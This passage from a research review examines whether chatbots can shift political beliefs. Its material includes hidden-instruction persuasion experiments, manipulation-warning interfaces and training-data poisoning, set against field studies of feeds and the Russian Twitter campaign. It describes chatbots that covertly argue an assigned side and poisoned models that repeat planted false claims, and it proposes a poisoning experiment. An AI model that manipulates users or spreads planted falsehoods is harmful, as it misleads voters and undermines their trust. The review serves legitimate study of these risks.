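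However, the three studies also differ in other ways. Autocomplete influences people by finishing their sentences rather than giving advice, and they can't argue with it as they can with a chatbot. In the DISARM study, people who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody has tested all three warnings on the same task, and Smith and colleagues cannot say which part of their interface produced the effect.

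Awareness did not always lead to resistance. People using DISARM simply carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages and questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. They rated the chatbot as much less ethical and reliable, but their intention to follow its advice fell by less.

### Why DISARM would miss a poisoned model

The interface could label the chatbot's tactics because the chatbot wrote down its plan before each reply. A real manipulator would not provide one. Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, and measured agreement between readers on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Two human readers' agreement with each other ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. A language model's agreement with the humans ranged from only 0.01 to 0.11, so the researchers gave up on this method.

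A poisoned model would be harder still, because it needs no hidden aim or tactic. If a chatbot had learned the Eastmere story, its written plan might be to mention a relevant safety record. A useful label would have to tell the voter that no reliable source supports the claim of a collapse, which requires checking facts instead of looking for manipulation.

The source of a claim might be easier to disclose. An interface could show voters that the chatbot had found only one account of the collapse, on an anonymous page. This would usually work only for claims the chatbot got through retrieval.

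### From instructed bias to poisoned training

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers created the bias by telling a model what to argue. A chatbot instructed this way usually makes its case throughout the conversation and adapts when the user objects. A chatbot that learned a false claim in training might mention it once, then admit when asked that it cannot find a source, which would weaken the effect. But a single false claim in an otherwise balanced answer gives the user less reason to be on guard.

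Exposure also differs. Everyone in the treatment groups met the slant, whereas in the invented figures for Eastmere, only about 3% of the answers voters received repeated the story. If one slanted answer moved a reader by 7 points, like the short messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the average effect on everyone who asked would be

0.03 × 7 ≈ 0.2 points

An attack through training could therefore seriously affect the people who receive the false answer but barely show up in an opinion poll.

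The participants were mostly paid volunteers from online platforms who had agreed to spend several minutes on a subject they might otherwise have ignored. Hackenburg and colleagues required only two exchanges, and people stayed for seven on average, so many were clearly interested. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would have such long political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life. Across the experiments, researchers also usually chose the topic. Shen and colleagues and Smith and colleagues let people pick from a list, which is more realistic. Still, a voter who asks about the flood barrier because their own street floods may be harder to mislead, or may read the answer more anxiously.

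An experiment could now test directly whether poisoning a model changes what its users believe. Researchers have poisoned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model of that size can change people's minds. Researchers could train such a model on planted text about an invented subject, let volunteers ask it ordinary questions, and tell them the truth afterwards. The volunteers would need to write their own questions, because using questions written by the researchers would bring back the problem that makes audits hard to interpret.

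Even that experiment would probably cover only one sitting. People who consult the same chatbot every day might come to trust it more, or might learn where it makes mistakes. Testing this requires longer studies, such as an eight-week field experiment.

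## Field studies of belief change outside the laboratory

Unlike survey experiments on persuasion, field studies follow people through more ordinary use of a chatbot or social media site, where a given subject may never come up. The effects are usually much smaller. None of these studies involved a poisoned model, but they are the best evidence on how often slanted material reaches people and how much it changes their beliefs.

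### Eight weeks with a quietly slanted assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, or on Claude Sonnet 5 if the user chose the advanced mode. After four weeks, when people had got used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

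- 1,422 people had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people had the same assistant without those instructions.
- 632 people also had the ordinary assistant, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

The hidden instructions told the assistant to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the user was already talking about a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it. They paid people $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

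Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 3.4% of the typical spread between people. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the quiet persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. The 0.034 effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point shift is not distinguishable from zero, since its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

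### Reach explains only part of the gap

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested questions about money to its home page. By the end, 60% of the first group had encountered UBI. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching the same share without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks. Overall, the assistant raised UBI in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations.

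This bottleneck cannot account for a tenfold gap by itself. Being in the first group raised a person's chance of hearing the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that figure gives the effect on the people who actually heard the argument:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Those people still changed their beliefs only about a fifth as much as the people who had the open conversation. Limited reach therefore explains a factor of about two in the overall difference, and something else explains the remaining factor of about five.

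Fading probably explains part of the remaining difference between the effects of the open conversation and the quiet argument. The final survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people had heard the quiet argument weeks earlier. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect on those who heard the argument was about 0.14. The quiet argument was also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. These explanations are tentative, because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

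Hearing the argument more often did not seem to shift people's views further. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's views moved no further than the bottom third's. Because this compares about two conversations with one, it provides little evidence about the effect of dozens.

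### What the experiment leaves open

Opinions about UBI depend partly on values, while the story that a flood barrier like Eastmere's collapsed in 2019 is a claim of fact. An earlier test on the same service suggests that this difference may matter. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to praise social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. Praise moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine weeks, and the last figure could have been chance.

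Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 standard deviations and was still down by about 0.10 eight weeks later. Opinion on banning social media for under-16s hardly moved. The factual belief therefore changed more than the policy view, and that change lasted better than the overall effect. These results come from one pilot that the researchers had not preregistered, and the belief was about what scientists think, which is easier to shift than a belief about something people have seen for themselves.

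The pilot also shows that a hidden slant can work reasonably well once people are discussing the subject. When a voter in Eastmere asks about the barrier, the attacker doesn't need to wait for an opening. The number of voters who ask limits the attacker's reach. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude and requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%. In 100 million conversations, that would be about 510,000 on elections or voting and 10,000 asking how to vote.

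A shift of one percentage point among a million voters is 10,000 votes, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects this small could decide a close election. But their assistant argued against whatever each person already believed. An attacker would push everyone in one direction and gain few votes from people who already agreed. If half the voters already agreed, the attacker would gain about 5,000 votes from the same effect.

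Longer exposure might have a larger effect, although the weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks. The researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the effect was so small. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted, or how consulting the same slanted assistant for years would affect people.

People who used the slanted assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that losing users would deter a company from slanting its assistant. That deterrent is much weaker for an outsider who poisons a model, because the developer is the one who loses users. The outsider's risk is that complaints lead the developer to find and remove the slant.

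### False votes and inverted charts

Some campaigns fake popularity instead of making arguments. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of a single fake vote on a news site where users vote each other's comments up or down. They gave randomly chosen new comments one false upvote or one false downvote and left the others alone. Over five months, the experiment covered 101,281 comments, which users viewed more than 10 million times and rated 308,515 times (UPI, 2013).

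Muchnik and colleagues found that a false upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. A false downvote did not have a matching effect because other users corrected it. This is the reverse of the theory about bandit algorithms, where lowering the rivals' rewards takes far less tampering than inflating the target's. People may be more inclined to defend a comment with an unfairly low score than to vote down one with an undeserved high score.

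The result depends on voters seeing earlier votes. A person who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up doesn't see how others rated it, so a false rating can't attract honest ones. If developers take preference data from public sites with visible scores, however, a false vote could attract honest votes that also enter the data. The experiment also measured only votes, and people can upvote a comment without believing it.

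For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts set up a website where 12,207 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. They showed some visitors inverted download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and people who saw the false chart downloaded fewer songs overall.

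*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery could happen. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose the better option, their choices give others a reason to do the same, until the better option takes the lead. This works for songs because anyone can listen to them and judge. A voter who reads that a barrier collapsed abroad has no similar way to check the claim, so a false consensus about it might last longer.

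### Changing what a feed shows

Social media feeds also learn from signals that outsiders can fake, since platforms rank posts largely by the clicks, likes and comments each post is predicted to get. Researchers have tested how changing the ranking affects people's politics. They changed it directly, without corrupting any signal, so these experiments show what a successful attacker might achieve but not how hard the attack would be.

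Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 US users of X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the site's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

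The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then chose to follow. Those accounts stay in a person's feed after the algorithm is turned off. This could also explain why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes. If the explanation is right, cleaning up a corrupted ranking would not immediately undo its effects. However, only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may react differently from others.

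Even a small change to a social media feed can affect how people feel about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. People viewed an average of 158 posts a day. One group saw about 11 extra posts a day that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and their feelings towards the other party cooled by 2.48 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Another group saw far fewer such posts and warmed by 2.11 degrees. Across all groups, 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of the site.

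*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was the longest experiment and had the most modest results. It tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Most of the algorithms favoured posts meant to bridge political divides, and one added news from reliable outlets. Together they reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on how much people knew about the news. The algorithms ran through a browser extension that worked only on desktop computers, so they didn't change what people saw on their phones.

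| Study | What changed | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | An assistant quietly argued against the user's view | 8 weeks | 0.034 standard deviations on UBI |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations on policy and current events |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None found |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile political posts | 1 week | 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party |
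| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile political posts | 1 week | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | 0.027 standard deviations less hostility between parties |

The outcomes differ too much for a strict ranking, and feelings about a party are not beliefs about facts. Still, X's algorithm moved opinions more than three times as far as the quietly slanted assistant did, most likely because people saw more political material on X. They can see dozens of political posts there a day, while users of the assistant averaged 1.2 conversations in eight weeks in which it argued for its side.

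### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The best-studied real operation is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter before the 2016 US election, using fake American accounts. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, compared the survey answers of 1,496 US Twitter users with the posts that would have appeared in their timelines. They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the vote.

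That total is misleading, because 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's timeline contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. Most of the effort to help Donald Trump therefore went to people who were likely to vote for him anyway.

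Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. For 17 of 18 measures of attitudes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but not one as large as the 0.12 from X's algorithm.

The estimate for votes is more informative. Exposure went with a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from Trump to 0.78 points towards. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, which might suggest that the operation could have decided the state. But the interval describes Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If the posts affected nobody else, the most they could plausibly have added to Trump's share is

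0.21 × 0.78 ≈ 0.16 points

The study could not randomly assign people to see Russian propaganda, so people who saw more of it may have differed in ways that hid an effect. It also covered only one platform and left out other parts of the Russian effort, such as hacking.

### The dispute over manufactured consensus

Researchers disagree about whether AI will make such operations much more effective. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human help. Each account could sound like a different local person, so readers who saw them agree would conclude that most people hold the view, and might then adopt it themselves.

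In this account, the 2016 operation shows the limits of human staff, who are expensive and slow. AI removes those limits, but another problem in 2016 was that the posts mostly reached a small group who already agreed with them. A swarm that could join many different communities might get around this, but no field study has measured whether one can. The best field evidence that fake approval attracts real approval comes from Muchnik and colleagues, who added false upvotes to comments on a news site and measured the effect on the comments' scores.

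Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to fill the web with text that ends up in language models' training data, and they cite the Pravda network as a sign that this has begun. Nobody has shown, however, that the network's pages changed a model's answers through training. Schroeder and colleagues are more careful in their warning about democracy, calling the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms are designed and run.

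The best-known sceptics, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so producing more of it changes little. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and rarely see the rest. AI would tip the balance towards misleading content only if it increased that content's appeal 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable content. Personalised messages don't solve the problem either, because reaching people costs more than writing the messages. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay later made a similar argument about voting.

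The field results mostly support the sceptics' view that reach is limited. The Russian posts were a tiny part of what people saw, 40% of the people with a slanted assistant never encountered the subject it was slanted on, and many of the operations that companies disclosed in 2026 had small audiences. The sceptics' argument about demand is less convincing. X's algorithm introduced people to conservative activists they had not been following, and those people then chose to follow them, so exposure created some of the demand.

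That argument also fits chatbots poorly. A voter who asks whether the Eastmere barrier is safe wants reliable information, but a poisoned chatbot would give them the false story anyway. Simon, Altay and Mercier mostly set this possibility aside. Writing in 2023, before chatbots had become a common way to look things up, they considered AI's accidental errors rather than planted ones. They expected these errors to mislead some people with little experience of the internet, but saw no clear way for them to become a serious risk to society.

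They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) discusses Africa, where it suggests operators could combine names, accents, religious symbols and local memories to make AI personas look like members of a particular community. It presents this as a plausible scenario, not as something anyone has measured. The field experiments above were all in the United States, so they can't show whether people elsewhere would be easier to persuade.

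### Propaganda that need not persuade

One reply to the sceptics is that an influence operation may have an effect even if its messages change no one's opinion. Eady and colleagues suggest that the 2016 operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to doubt the election. Schroeder and colleagues add that spreading distrust was one of the agency's aims, and that some attackers may want to be discovered.

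The evidence for this is mixed. People who used the slanted assistant were more likely to find it biased, but their trust in it did not measurably fall. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about party bias made people less willing to accept accurate corrections from a chatbot. In Eastmere, the opponent might therefore gain just from a rumour that somebody had tampered with the chatbot, if the rumour led voters to ignore its accurate account of the barrier's safety.

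The reply can also become impossible to test if an operation counts as a success both when people believe it and when journalists expose it, because no result would then count as a failure. To test it, researchers would have to measure trust in elections or in chatbots before and after an exposure, ideally comparing people who heard about the operation with people who did not.

Simon, Altay and Mercier warn that exaggerated alarm about AI can reduce trust in accurate news. Journalists and companies who expose an influence operation could limit this loss of trust by reporting how many people it reached. For the Russian accounts on Twitter, that would have meant giving the 1% figure alongside the 32 million.
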